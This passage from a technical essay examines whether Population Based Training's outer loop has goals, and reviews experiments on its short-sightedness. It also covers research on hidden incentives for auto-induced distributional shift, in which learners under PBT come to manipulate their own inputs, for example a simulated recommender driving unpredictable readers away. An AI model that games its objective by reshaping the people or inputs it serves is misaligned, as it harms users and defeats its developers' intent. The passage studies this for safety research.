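But each copy changes which options exist later. When worker 7 takes over worker 3's weights, its own are gone, and so is anything that further training might have made of them. Halfway through a run, no worker can still try a schedule that begins with a high learning rate unless some surviving lineage began with one. How good a setting is also depends on earlier choices, because a learning rate that suits one network may ruin another. In these respects the population is like the missile, with one path through training and no way back. (A version that saved every network and could restart from any of them would be closer to selection.)

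In Demski's account, a chess program has to control a real game, in which every move counts, but it chooses each move by selection, searching through many continuations before it plays one. PBT, by contrast, cannot try a setting without training under it. It is more like ten games in progress, where someone periodically clears the two worst boards and sets up copies of the best positions on them.

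Demski also has trouble classifying natural selection. It seems obvious to him that it is a selection process, yet it looks much more like a process in which every step counts than a search where only the final answer matters. He suggests that the distinction between selection and control may separate two kinds of analysis, and that some systems need both. That seems right for PBT. A run can be treated as a selection process if the aim is just to get a good network at the end, but working out whether this round's copying will hurt that network is a control problem.

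The three ways of drawing the boundary give these results:

| Test | Copying rule alone | Whole population | Population with its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery after damage | Makes repairs, but has no state of its own to restore | Recovers from damaged weights; follows a damaged score | Can recover from both, if someone notices |
| Intentional stance | Adds nothing to reading the code | Useful if the goal is a high score at the next comparison | Useful, but mostly because the developers have beliefs and desires |
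| Adaptation to changed consequences | Fails | Passes for settings and surviving weights | Passes for the copying rule as well |
| Search against a written objective | Sorts options that other parts produce | Passes | Passes, though much of what the developers want is not written down |
| Selection or control | Selection | Some of each | Closer to selection, if they can afford to repeat whole runs |

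### Natural selection as an agent

Biologists have long had a version of this dispute, because natural selection also works by copying and culling. Veit uses the term "agential thinking" for modelling something as choosing in order to achieve a goal. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguished two types of it. Type 1 applies to what evolution produces, as when we say that a cactus grows spines to keep herbivores away. Type 2 applies to natural selection itself, as when people say that Mother Nature chose the spines.

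Okasha accepts much of type 1, provided the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal. Wilson thinks such unity can only be a matter of degree, since people have conflicting motives and still count as agents.

Okasha finds type 2 more doubtful because it suggests a directed process leading to ever fitter and finally perfect organisms. Evolutionary theory doesn't support this as a general claim, since the models in which selection maximises fitness depend on restrictive assumptions. Okasha's objection is not that natural selection has no mind, which is also true of a cactus. Veit agrees in his essay review *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021) that type 2 is probably more harmful than useful, though he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

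Some of the arguments against type 2 are weaker when the fitness function is written down. A biologist has to infer afterwards what natural selection was responding to, and can easily get it wrong, whereas anyone can read PBT's `eval` function before the run starts. Biologists also have reason to avoid talk of purpose because creationists exploit it, but that reason doesn't apply to PBT, which does have designers.

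The doubt about maximisation does apply to the loop. The convergence theorem of Borghi and colleagues also rests on restrictive assumptions, and under their copying rule selection can even lower the average score. Someone who thinks of the loop as an agent pursuing the best settings is unlikely to expect such a drop.

Unity of purpose is also a problem for PBT. When Borghi and colleagues gave the workers misleading losses in a simulation, the inner loop undid part of the outer loop's gains. Treating the population as one agent is more reasonable when the loss and the score agree.

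Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, is wary of agential thinking of both types. In passages that Veit quotes, he calls it "something of a trap", because explanations in terms of agendas are so satisfying that people struggle to settle for anything else. He also argues that an agent has to last long enough to pursue its goal, so agential thinking leads us to see lasting things where there is really a succession of new ones.

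When we say that worker 7 improved from 12 points to 41 in the earlier ten-worker PBT example, "worker 7" refers to a numbered place in the population. The network that scored 12 no longer exists, and the one that scored 41 grew out of worker 3's.

Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had given no examples of agential thinking misleading biologists. Veit tries to supply some. One concerns the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which forms mats held together by a glue that the cells secrete. Some mutants live in the mat without making glue, and eventually it collapses. Biologists called these mutants "cheats", which makes them sound like something selection should remove. But cells without glue can also leave a doomed mat and start new ones. In a 2014 experiment, Hammerschmidt and colleagues found that groups did better under a life cycle that included the cheats than under one that purged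 them. Veit thinks the name had made it harder to see that the cheats might benefit the group.

Some PBT terms are also loaded. Isaac Sim's documentation calls low-scoring workers "underperformers", but a worker may score low because its settings only improve results later. The word makes it easy to forget that replacing such a worker loses those later gains.

### Three positions

One could hold that PBT is a filter without goals, and that only its products can have them. This fits the code, in which `exploit` compares numbers and copies files. It also fits Okasha's distinction, since we can say that a cactus has spines in order to survive without saying that natural selection wanted anything. The dropout schedule in the translation experiment would then be the result of sorting without an aim, like the large stones left on top of a sieve.

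But a sieve sorts stones only once, and it had no part in making them. Demski gives the same reason for thinking a simple filter is a weak form of optimisation. PBT trains its winners further and compares their descendants, which is how two stuck workers could reach an optimum that neither could reach alone.

The claim about products is also shaky, because the training process fits Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test better than the finished policy does. Some finished policies may be exceptions. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on slow learning processes that govern faster ones, describes a network with a memory in a maze where the reward sometimes switches sides. After a few failures on one side, the network starts going to the other, although its weights do not change. It seems to pass at least a limited version of the test, whereas a network that always turned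 left would not, even if the same kind of training had produced it.

A different view is that the loop is an instrument, and the only goal is that of the developers, who choose the score. If the scoring function breaks or copying starts to do harm, only they can fix it. Kenton and colleagues lend this view some support when they remark that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

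The difficulty is that an instrument can have a goal as well. The people who launch a guided missile choose its target, and the missile still steers towards it. While nobody is watching, the developers' goal may also be a poor guide to what the loop does. If the sign error appears at midnight and they find it at eight in the morning, the score in the program explains those eight hours of copying, and their wish for good players does not. The instrument view explains where the score came from. (Whether the developers intended the results is a separate question, as it is for breeders.)

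That leaves the view that the loop has a goal of its own. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* provides material for a strong case for this view, though it does not argue for it. Its central idea is that a slow but reliable outer standard can correct fast inner learning that has gone wrong. A company can manage itself by whatever internal targets it likes, but it eventually goes bankrupt if they don't lead to profits. The essay gives the same account of the agents that DeepMind trained with PBT to play capture the flag. Gradient descent worked on rewards for events within each game, while copying depended on who won. If some agents learned to collect points but lose matches, selection would in time replace them with better ones. So gradient descent does not optimize the outer standard in any worker, and that standard outlasts every network in the population. The toy problem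 with the altered score also supports the view that the loop has its own goal, since changing only the outer standard changed where the pair ended up.

This case has two weak points. First, unlike bankruptcy, which is a fact about a company, `eval` is code that can be wrong, and the loop follows it anyway. Second, the outer loop can correct a bad behavior only if some lineage is free of it. If all ten workers have learned to collect points and lose, `exploit` has nothing better to copy until altered settings or further training produce an exception.

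Even so, the population steers towards high scores by adjusting which networks and settings continue. This goes beyond gradient descent and is enough for goal-directedness in the modest sense of the definition, but it does not make PBT an agent in any richer sense. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), a chapter on the agency of organisms, treats agents as only a subset of goal-directed systems, and PBT lacks much of what people usually expect of an agent. It has no model of its situation and does not plan. The goal is the loop's own in that it need not appear in any worker's loss, but the loop did not choose it and does nothing to keep it. If a developer edits `eval` during a run, the population has a different goal from the next round on.

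## Experiments on which part of the loop does the work and how far ahead it looks

If the loop's goal is a high score, experiments can show how much of that score comes from copying and whether the loop ever keeps a run that is behind now but would win later.

### The comparisons of 2017

Jaderberg and colleagues mostly compared PBT with random search, using the same number of workers and training steps for both. They reported results for the best worker in each population.

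| Task | Workers | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 DeepMind Lab levels (3D mazes and memory tasks) | 40 | 93% of human performance | 106% |
| Four Atari games | 80 | 147% of human performance | 181% |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | 36% of human performance | 39% |
| English-to-German translation, test set | 32 | 22.30 BLEU | 22.65 BLEU |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score of 6.45 | 6.89 |

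The last two baselines were stronger than plain random search. People had already tuned the translation settings by hand and with Bayesian optimisation, so even a gain of 0.35 BLEU is respectable, though the network was small and performed well below the best systems of the time. For image generation, the baseline used the best of several hand-designed learning-rate schedules. The Inception score measures how recognisable and varied the images are. The outer loop ranked workers by a variant of this score that took less compute and used a different classifier, and the gain carried over to the standard version.

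These results don't show why PBT outperformed random search, because the two methods differ in three ways: PBT copies weights between workers, copies settings between workers, and changes settings during training.

### Taking the loop apart

To separate these effects, Jaderberg and colleagues trained 20 workers on each of four DeepMind Lab levels with parts of the loop switched off. In one version, workers copied and altered settings but kept their own weights, and in another they copied only weights.

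| Level | Random search | Settings only | Weights only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe colour | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Full PBT did best on three of the four levels. When each score is divided by the random-search score for the same level and the ratios are averaged, full PBT is 22% ahead of random search, copying only weights is 5% ahead, and copying only settings is 23% behind. Copying only settings may do badly because a learning rate that suits a well-trained network can be wrong for the network that adopts it. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that copying weights alone brings some improvement, but it beat random search on two levels and did worse on the other two, with no measure of spread, so the 5% average gain could easily be due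 to chance.

The weights-only version is also an imperfect test, because a good network may be copied to a worker with terrible settings. Doulazmi and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all 32 workers the same default settings throughout. The workers were learning to control simulated bodies in Brax, a physics simulator, and differed only by chance. On two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying weights beat 32 independent runs. So some of PBT's benefit comes from copying networks that did well by chance, without any tuning. When the loop also tuned the settings, performance on both tasks fell.

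Another 2017 experiment tested whether PBT merely finds good fixed settings. Jaderberg and colleagues took the settings PBT had reached by the end of training and used them from the start. This did worse than full PBT, which suggests changing the settings during training matters. But the fixed settings were a fairly weak baseline, since a learning rate that has fallen to suit the end of training is likely to be too low for the beginning.

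A better test is to replay the whole schedule. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) used PBT to tune the learning rate of an image classifier on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training images. They then traced the best network's history and trained a new network from scratch on the same schedule. The original network classified 70.9% of the test images correctly and the new one 71.7%, though the new one had 10,000 extra training images that the search had held back for scoring. On this task, the schedule seems to account for nearly the whole result, and a single network can follow it without any copying. Copying weights matters more in reinforcement learning, where chance plays a bigger part.

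Jaderberg and colleagues also varied the population size on the four Atari games. With 10 workers, PBT did no better than random search on two of them, averaging 1,511 points against 1,742 on Amidar and 5,509 against 5,635 on Ms. Pac-Man. With 80 workers, it scored clearly higher on both, with 3,018 against 2,055 and 9,001 against 6,506. They say small populations do poorly because PBT is greedy and needs enough variety to avoid getting stuck.

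### Why late payoffs get lost

An algorithm is greedy if it picks the best immediate option at each step without accounting for what that rules out later. PBT is greedy because it ranks workers by their current scores, so it can discard a setting that would have led to better scores later.

The learning rate is the standard example. When the rate is high, gradient descent makes fast progress but keeps overshooting, so the network scores worse than it could with what it has learned. Cutting the rate lets the weights settle, and the score jumps at once, but further progress is slow. Good hand-made schedules therefore keep the rate high for much of the training and cut it later.

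In an invented example, two runs, H and L, start as identical copies with a score of 50. Overshooting at the high rate lowers their scores by 10 points. H keeps the high rate and gains 3 points per interval. L cuts its rate immediately, which reduces the loss from overshooting to 1 point, but then gains only half a point per interval. After ten intervals, H cuts its rate too.

| Intervals since the split | Score of H | Score of L |
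|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 53 | 59.5 |
| 3 | 59 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 62 | 61 |
| 10 | 80 | 64 |
| 11, after H cuts its rate | 89.5 | 64.5 |

If the loop compares the two after one interval, L is 6.5 points ahead. If that puts H in the bottom fifth and L in the top fifth, H may become a copy of L, and the run then never records the 89.5. If the loop first compares them after four intervals, H is ahead. Under truncation selection, H could also survive the early rounds by staying mid-ranking, but every worker that cuts its rate pushes H further down the ranking.

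In the ImageNet experiment, the loss was 4.9 percentage points. Dalibard and Jaderberg ran PBT five times with 50 workers, comparing them every 2,400 training steps (roughly two passes through the data). PBT cut the learning rate early, and its replayed schedules averaged 71.7% accuracy on the test images. A hand-tuned schedule, which divides the rate by ten after 30, 60 and 80 passes, averaged 76.6%.

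In reinforcement learning, Doulazmi and colleagues found that the damage may show up only in long runs. They compared workers every million steps and let PBT tune the learning rate and a setting that encourages exploration. The scores below are typical results over seven repeats, excluding the most extreme ones.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps |
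|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

After 50 million steps, Brax's usual training length for most of these tasks, PBT was ahead of random search or nearly level with it on every task except Humanoid. After a billion steps, PBT was behind on four of the five tasks. On Walker2D, PBT gained almost nothing from the extra steps, while random search more than doubled its own score. Random search never copies anything, so copying and the changes of settings that come with it must have hurt PBT's results.

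Doulazmi and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In hyperparameter collapse, workers with lower learning rates keep winning until no worker can move far enough to find a better solution. One PBT run on Humanoid stopped improving after 340 million steps. Workers on this task can get stuck in poor solutions, such as running on one leg, because a worker that tries to leave one scores badly for a long time. In diversity collapse, repeated copying fills the population with near-identical networks. This can happen even if the settings never change. When every worker used the same default settings, PBT still fell behind independent runs on some tasks.

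### Searching harder for the next score

Several versions of PBT choose new settings more cleverly by replacing the random changes in `explore` with Bayesian optimisation, which still looks for the settings that will raise the score most by the next comparison. The first, Population-Based Bandits (PB2), came with a proof that was supposed to link these short-term gains to the best final performance.

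Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, found a gap in the proof. If $F_t$ is the score after round $t$, the final score is the starting score plus all the gains along the way:

$$F_T = F_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (F_t - F_{t-1}).$$

Anyone who chooses the whole schedule at once can therefore maximise the final score by maximising the sum. But PB2 chooses settings one round at a time, with earlier choices already fixed, and picking the largest gain in each round may not give the largest sum. In the invented example, a method that takes the largest immediate gain chooses L, which gains 9.5 points in the first interval, over H, which gains 3. L then gains only 0.5 in each of the next ten intervals, for a total of 14.5, while H gains 3 in each of the first ten and 9.5 in the last, for a total of 39.5.

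Chebykin and colleagues conclude that PB2 and its successors are guaranteed to approach the results of the greediest schedule, which is the best one only if early choices don't limit later results. (The convergence theorem of Borghi and colleagues avoids this difficulty because the weights in its reduced model keep no trace of earlier settings.)

The experiments fit the theory. *Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning* (Chebykin, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes the study, describes two toy problems. In the first, the best strategy is to cut a setting to zero as fast as possible, and the Bayesian versions did this faster than ordinary PBT. The second adds a growing penalty for departing from a steady, gradual cut. The Bayesian versions again cut the setting quickly, and the penalties eventually stopped their progress, while ordinary PBT did better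 because it was less effective at finding the quick gain.

The same thing happened with real image classifiers, in populations of 22. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the newest Bayesian version cut the learning rate fastest and led after about 5,000 training steps. PB2 led after about 10,000, and ordinary PBT later overtook it. FIRE PBT, a version that Dalibard and Jaderberg designed to be less greedy, was the worst at first but eventually won.

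Greedy selection didn't always hurt results. With 100 rounds of selection, a Bayesian version finished first on both the Hopper and Humanoid control tasks. Chebykin also varied the number of rounds while keeping total training fixed. On the image tasks, ordinary PBT did better with 10 rounds than with 3 because it had more chances to try new settings. It got worse with 30 rounds because each comparison then favored even quicker gains. The control tasks showed no clear pattern, and no version did best in every case.

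### Building in a longer view

FIRE PBT is designed to detect progress that the current score hides. It divides the workers into small sub-populations. The first ranks its workers by their scores, as usual, and so tends towards a low learning rate. To identify networks in the second that would do well if they switched to that low rate, FIRE PBT adds workers called evaluators. An evaluator copies the weights of a network from the second sub-population, takes the settings of the best worker in the first, and trains for a while. The original network is rated fitter if the evaluator's score rises faster than those of other evaluators that pass through a similar score. If a statistical test shows that the evaluator is improving faster than the worker whose settings it took, that worker copies the evaluator's weights.

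In the invented example, H is still behind L after three intervals, with 59 points against 60.5. But an evaluator can reveal what H has learned by training H's weights at L's low rate for one interval. They then score 68.5, while L reaches only 61.

With 50 workers on ImageNet, the schedules that FIRE PBT found averaged 76.5% accuracy when replayed, almost matching the 76.6% from hand-tuning. But FIRE PBT assumes that when two networks have similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. Doulazmi and colleagues consider this quite a strong assumption.

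Their alternative, Multiple-Frequencies PBT, measures long-term performance by letting some workers train longer between rounds. It divides the 32 workers into four groups of eight, which hold their rounds every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. A worker that is doing badly in a fast group may copy both the weights and the settings of a better network in a slower group. A worker in a slow group may copy weights from a fast group but not settings, so the low learning rates of the fast groups can't spread to the slow ones. After a billion steps, this method beat both PBT and random search on all five tasks, scoring 23,793 points on Humanoid and 9,545 on Walker2D.

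Making the interval longer also helped, but the best length depended on the task. Of the four intervals, ordinary PBT did best with 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah.

*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2026) adjusts the interval during the run. The method starts with an interval of 1% of the training budget and, when progress stalls, restarts with an interval twice as long. At a restart, it shrinks the old weights and adds noise to them, so that the networks keep some of what they have learned but can still move elsewhere. It also gives half the population entirely new weights. It chooses new starting settings with a statistical model, based on the best scores that descendants of earlier starting settings reached.

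Chebykin and colleagues tested Iterated PBT on eight image and control tasks with only eight workers. On average, it clearly beat five earlier versions of PBT whose intervals had not been tuned for the task. They then ran each rival with four different intervals and kept the best result for each task. The newest Bayesian version now came out slightly ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant, and Iterated PBT still beat the other four with a quarter of the computing. Iterated PBT performed substantially worse when it was not allowed to lengthen the interval. FIRE PBT came last among the PBT versions in these tests, probably because eight workers are too few to divide into sub-populations.

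### Mutation rates that evolve too low

Selection can be short-sighted even without gradient descent. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete in a simulated world. Jaderberg and colleagues cite this study among the work most analogous to PBT. A high mutation rate harms a population in the short term, because most mutations that have an effect are harmful, but it also produces the rare improvements that the population needs later.

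Clune and colleagues first held the mutation rate fixed at each of 15 values for about 15,000 generations. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. They then let the rate evolve. In populations that started with a lower rate, it stayed at less than a hundredth of the best rate. In populations that started at 10, it fell past the best rate and kept falling. On a logarithmic scale, final fitness averaged 14.45 at the best fixed rate, but 4.61 and 1.23 in the populations whose rates could evolve.

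Direct competition between two kinds of otherwise identical organisms showed why. One kind had the best long-term mutation rate, and the other did not mutate. In all 50 runs, the non-mutating kind drove out the other within 40 generations, leaving descendants that could never adapt again.

This short-sightedness depended on how long improvements took to arrive. In a simpler world where every step towards a better design raised fitness, evolved mutation rates came close to the best one. They fell far below it when Clune and colleagues added a wide "valley", where organisms had to pass through several worse designs to reach a better one. In one test, organisms with the best rate for such a world, 0.24, competed against organisms with a rate of 0.06. The higher rate took over in 149 of 250 runs and the lower rate in 24, with the rest undecided after 300 generations. When a single organism with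 the higher rate started on the far side of the valley, so that its lineage didn't have to wait for the improvement, the higher rate took over in 242 runs and the lower rate in none.

Selection can also favour large changes if they help soon enough. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* (2010) describes Earl and Deem's simulations of protein evolution, in which larger mutations became dominant when the environment changed faster or more drastically.

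Like a mutation rate, the learning rate in PBT creates a conflict between a disadvantage now and a benefit later, and a lineage has to survive until the benefit arrives. It isn't itself a mutation rate, because gradient descent doesn't change weights at random.

This narrows the goal we can reasonably attribute to PBT. Suppose two tasks give identical scores for the first ten rounds, but a high learning rate starts to improve scores in round eleven of one task and never does in the other. With the same random choices, PBT makes the same copies in both tasks for ten rounds. By then, it may have no workers with a high learning rate left. So although the population passed Kenton and colleagues' test of adapting to changed consequences, it adapts only to consequences that show up in the scores soon enough.

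Iterated PBT has a slightly longer horizon, because a setting's later results influence which settings are chosen at the next restart. But its designers had to add that rule, just as Dalibard and Jaderberg had to add the evaluators. The 2017 algorithm has no way to detect that its interval is too short, and Doulazmi and colleagues could tell only because they had also run random search.

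## Experiments on incentives that only the outer loop responds to

PBT often loses a payoff that arrives many rounds later, but some of the learners it governs respond to no future reward at all. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested what happens when PBT governs such myopic learners. They left the rewards unchanged and added only the outer loop, and the learners' behaviour sometimes reversed. This is the most direct evidence that PBT can add a direction that gradient descent lacks. (An earlier version, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, appeared at a 2019 workshop with Shane Legg as a further author.)

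### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

The study is about systems that change their own inputs. Suppose developers score a news recommender by how accurately it predicts readers' clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its audience until the remaining readers are easy to predict. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning works and drivers stop encountering the situations it warns about. But the recommender's developers did not want it to raise its score by driving away unpredictable readers.

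An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

In the news example, the incentive to drive readers away exists if some readers are harder to predict than others. It can be hidden from a recommender that adjusts only to the accuracy of its latest prediction, but an outer loop that compares recommenders after their audiences have had time to change may reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not act on it, because working out which articles drive people away could be too difficult. A recommender may also lose readers by accident, even when the incentive is hidden.

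If a learner does not pursue an incentive, we can't tell whether the incentive was hidden or the task was too hard. Krueger and colleagues avoided this ambiguity with two environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

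In the first environment, a learner chooses at every step to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it chose one step earlier:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last step | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last step | −1 | −1/2 |

In either row, defecting now gains 1/2. But cooperating adds 1 to the next step's reward, so constant cooperation earns 0 a step and constant defection −1/2. If $c_t$ is 1 when the learner cooperates at step $t$ and 0 when it defects, the reward is

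$$r_t = c_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}c_t - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A learner that cooperates with probability $p$ at each step earns an average of $(p-1)/2$ per step. Raising $p therefore raises the long-run average reward, although it lowers the reward for the present action.

The inner loop is REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so each action gets credit only for the reward of the same step. Such a learner should end up defecting, which counts as passing. Cooperation counts as failure because it shows that training has responded to an effect on the future that the myopic learner was supposed to ignore. Without an outer loop, the learners almost always passed.

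Krueger and colleagues then added PBT, which ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. It used truncation selection, but after each round it perturbed the learning rate of every learner, not just the copied ones. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated.

The ranking favours cooperators even though it uses the reward of a single step. A learner with a settled policy gets the best possible score, 1/2, if it happens to cooperate on the second-last step and defect on the last, and the worst, −1, if it happens to do the reverse. These two outcomes are equally likely, each with probability $p(1-p)$, so they don't favour either kind of learner. Cooperators have the advantage because cooperating twice scores 0 and defecting twice scores −1/2.

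### Selection with an interval of one step

This explanation seems to need an interval of at least two steps, so that a learner can benefit from its own cooperation before PBT scores it. But PBT also produced cooperation with an interval of one step.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners, no gradient descent, and a round of copying after every step. All five have been cooperating when the first, A1, switches to defection. They describe the first two steps and say that the cycle then repeats. Following the same rules for longer gives a more definite result:

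| Step | A1 | A2 | Each of the other three | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | A2 copies A1 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | A1 copies A2; both already defect |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | A1 copies a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | A1 copies a cooperator again |
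| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | A2 copies a cooperator |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperates, 0 | A2 copies a cooperator again |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | All are level |

Defection spreads once and then dies out. Copying replaces a learner's policy but not its history, so a learner that starts defecting gets one good score from its earlier cooperation. After that, its own past defection lowers its scores.

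The same rules also keep a population of defectors defecting. A lone learner that switches to cooperation scores −1 on that step while the rest score −1/2, so it finishes last and copies a defector. With an interval of two, it would score −1 on the first step and 0 on the second, and PBT would rank it first. So in this simplified version, an interval of one can preserve cooperation but not start it. The real experiments began with random policies, many of which already cooperated often.

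### Interval length and population size

Krueger and colleagues predicted and found more cooperation with shorter intervals, because the outer loop then intervenes more often. The settings they report allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Each policy is a single number, which an S-shaped function converts into a probability $d$ of defecting. With a learning rate of $\eta$, an average REINFORCE step raises that number by $\frac{\eta}{2}d(1-d)$. Starting from an even chance, a learner reaches 90% defection after about 27 steps if $\eta$ is 1, and after about 2,700 if $\eta$ is 0.01. Those were the limits of the starting range for the learning rate. (The estimate ignores noise, which is considerable at the higher rate.)

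With an interval of 100, the fastest learners are therefore committed defectors before PBT first compares them, whereas with an interval of one, even they go through about 27 rounds of selection before reaching that point. The estimate also suggests that PBT may preserve cooperation by selecting for low learning rates as well as cooperative weights, because a cooperator with a low learning rate stays cooperative for longer.

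Krueger and colleagues also found more cooperation in larger populations, testing 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. They expected this because a larger population is more likely to contain an exceptional cooperator, which PBT can then copy. Because the starting policies came from a normal distribution, we can estimate that the most cooperative of 10 learners typically begins by cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96%. Gradient descent also changes a learner that cooperates 96% of the time only about a seventh as fast as one that cooperates half the time, which gives PBT more time to copy it.

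### The prediction test

The second unit test uses supervised learning, where the learner predicts values instead of choosing actions. It receives no inputs and makes two predictions at each step. The first target depends on a hidden state of the environment. In one state it varies randomly around zero with variance $\sigma^2$, and in the other, the easy state, it is exactly zero. The second target always varies randomly around zero with variance 1. If the second prediction is above 0.5, the environment enters the easy state for the next step.

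The best prediction for the present step is zero for both targets. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second target adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on that target, but removes $\sigma^2$ from the error on the first target at the next step. Over many steps, this lowers the total error whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, the total squared error averages 2 a step for the honest predictor and about 1.25 for the manipulative one.

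Gradient descent moves both predictions towards the observed targets, which average zero, and its calculation doesn't connect the second prediction to the next state. Learners trained with gradient descent alone passed the test. Adding PBT, which ranked the learners by their loss on the last step of the interval, often raised the second prediction. The effect can therefore occur outside games and without REINFORCE.

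### Longer horizon or correlation with the past

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. First, the outer loop optimises over a longer period than the inner loop. Second, a learner's present policy correlates with the state it is in. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so cooperators tend to collect the reward for past cooperation, and PBT copies them because of that reward. The second mechanism doesn't require optimising beyond the present step, which is how PBT could produce cooperation with an interval of one.

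To check the two separately, they ran a control for each. In the first, REINFORCE replaced PBT as the outer loop and adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one step, as the payoffs predict. Over $T$ steps, always cooperating instead of always defecting gives up $T/2$ in reward and gains $T-1$, because the benefit of the last action falls outside the interval. The net gain is $T/2 - 1$, which is a loss of 1/2 for one step, zero for two, and a gain of 4 for ten. A longer horizon is therefore enough by itself, and outer loops other than PBT can reveal the incentive.

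The second control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates the reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore future rewards and to choose at random one time in ten. If cooperation and defection were equally common on the previous step, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, so the learner would defect. But the learner mostly repeats the action with the higher estimate, so its estimate for cooperation comes largely from steps that follow cooperation.

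In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An occasional random defection earned 1/2 and raised the estimate for defection until the learner switched to defecting. Further defections then earned −1/2 each and lowered the estimate again. Both estimates stayed near −0.07.

This control is weaker than the three-in-five figure suggests. Of all 30 runs, including those five, only 10 learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues had given every learner in these runs an artificial memory of one bad experience with defection and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this preparation, the learner always came to defect. But where learners did come to cooperate, cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The control shows that correlation alone can undo myopia, though PBT did so without a prepared start.

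### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated the news example, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, one reader arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on an article. Seeing a topic at the top always increases that type of reader's interest in it. Readers of that type also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article. The network learns by gradient descent to predict clicks.

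The experiment compared 20 independent learners with 20 learners under PBT, in 20 trials with matched random seeds. Every 10 steps, PBT compared the learners' accuracy and copied only weights, so any difference between the two groups came from copying rather than from better hyperparameters.

With PBT, accuracy rose faster, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up nearly the whole audience. Audiences shifted without PBT too, because Krueger and colleagues had designed the environment that way. They claim that PBT increased the shift.

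More accurate recommenders might change their audiences more however they were trained, so the researchers also compared the two groups at equal accuracy. PBT caused less shift than independent training at low accuracy, and more shift only above 60% accuracy. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

That reading is plausible, but other explanations are possible. The comparison averages over all time-steps, so a population that reaches high accuracy early contributes many late measurements, when its audiences have had longer to drift. Drift also raises accuracy, since a uniform audience is easier to predict. The pattern held under other settings only if the mix of readers started out nearly even and changed faster than readers' interests did.

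### Context swapping

The proposed remedy is context swapping. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to another copy at every step, in a fixed rotation. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner visits the same copy twice between rounds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this breaks the link between a learner's past and its reward. If the previous occupant cooperates with probability $q$ and the present one with probability $p$, the present one's expected reward is

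$$q - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

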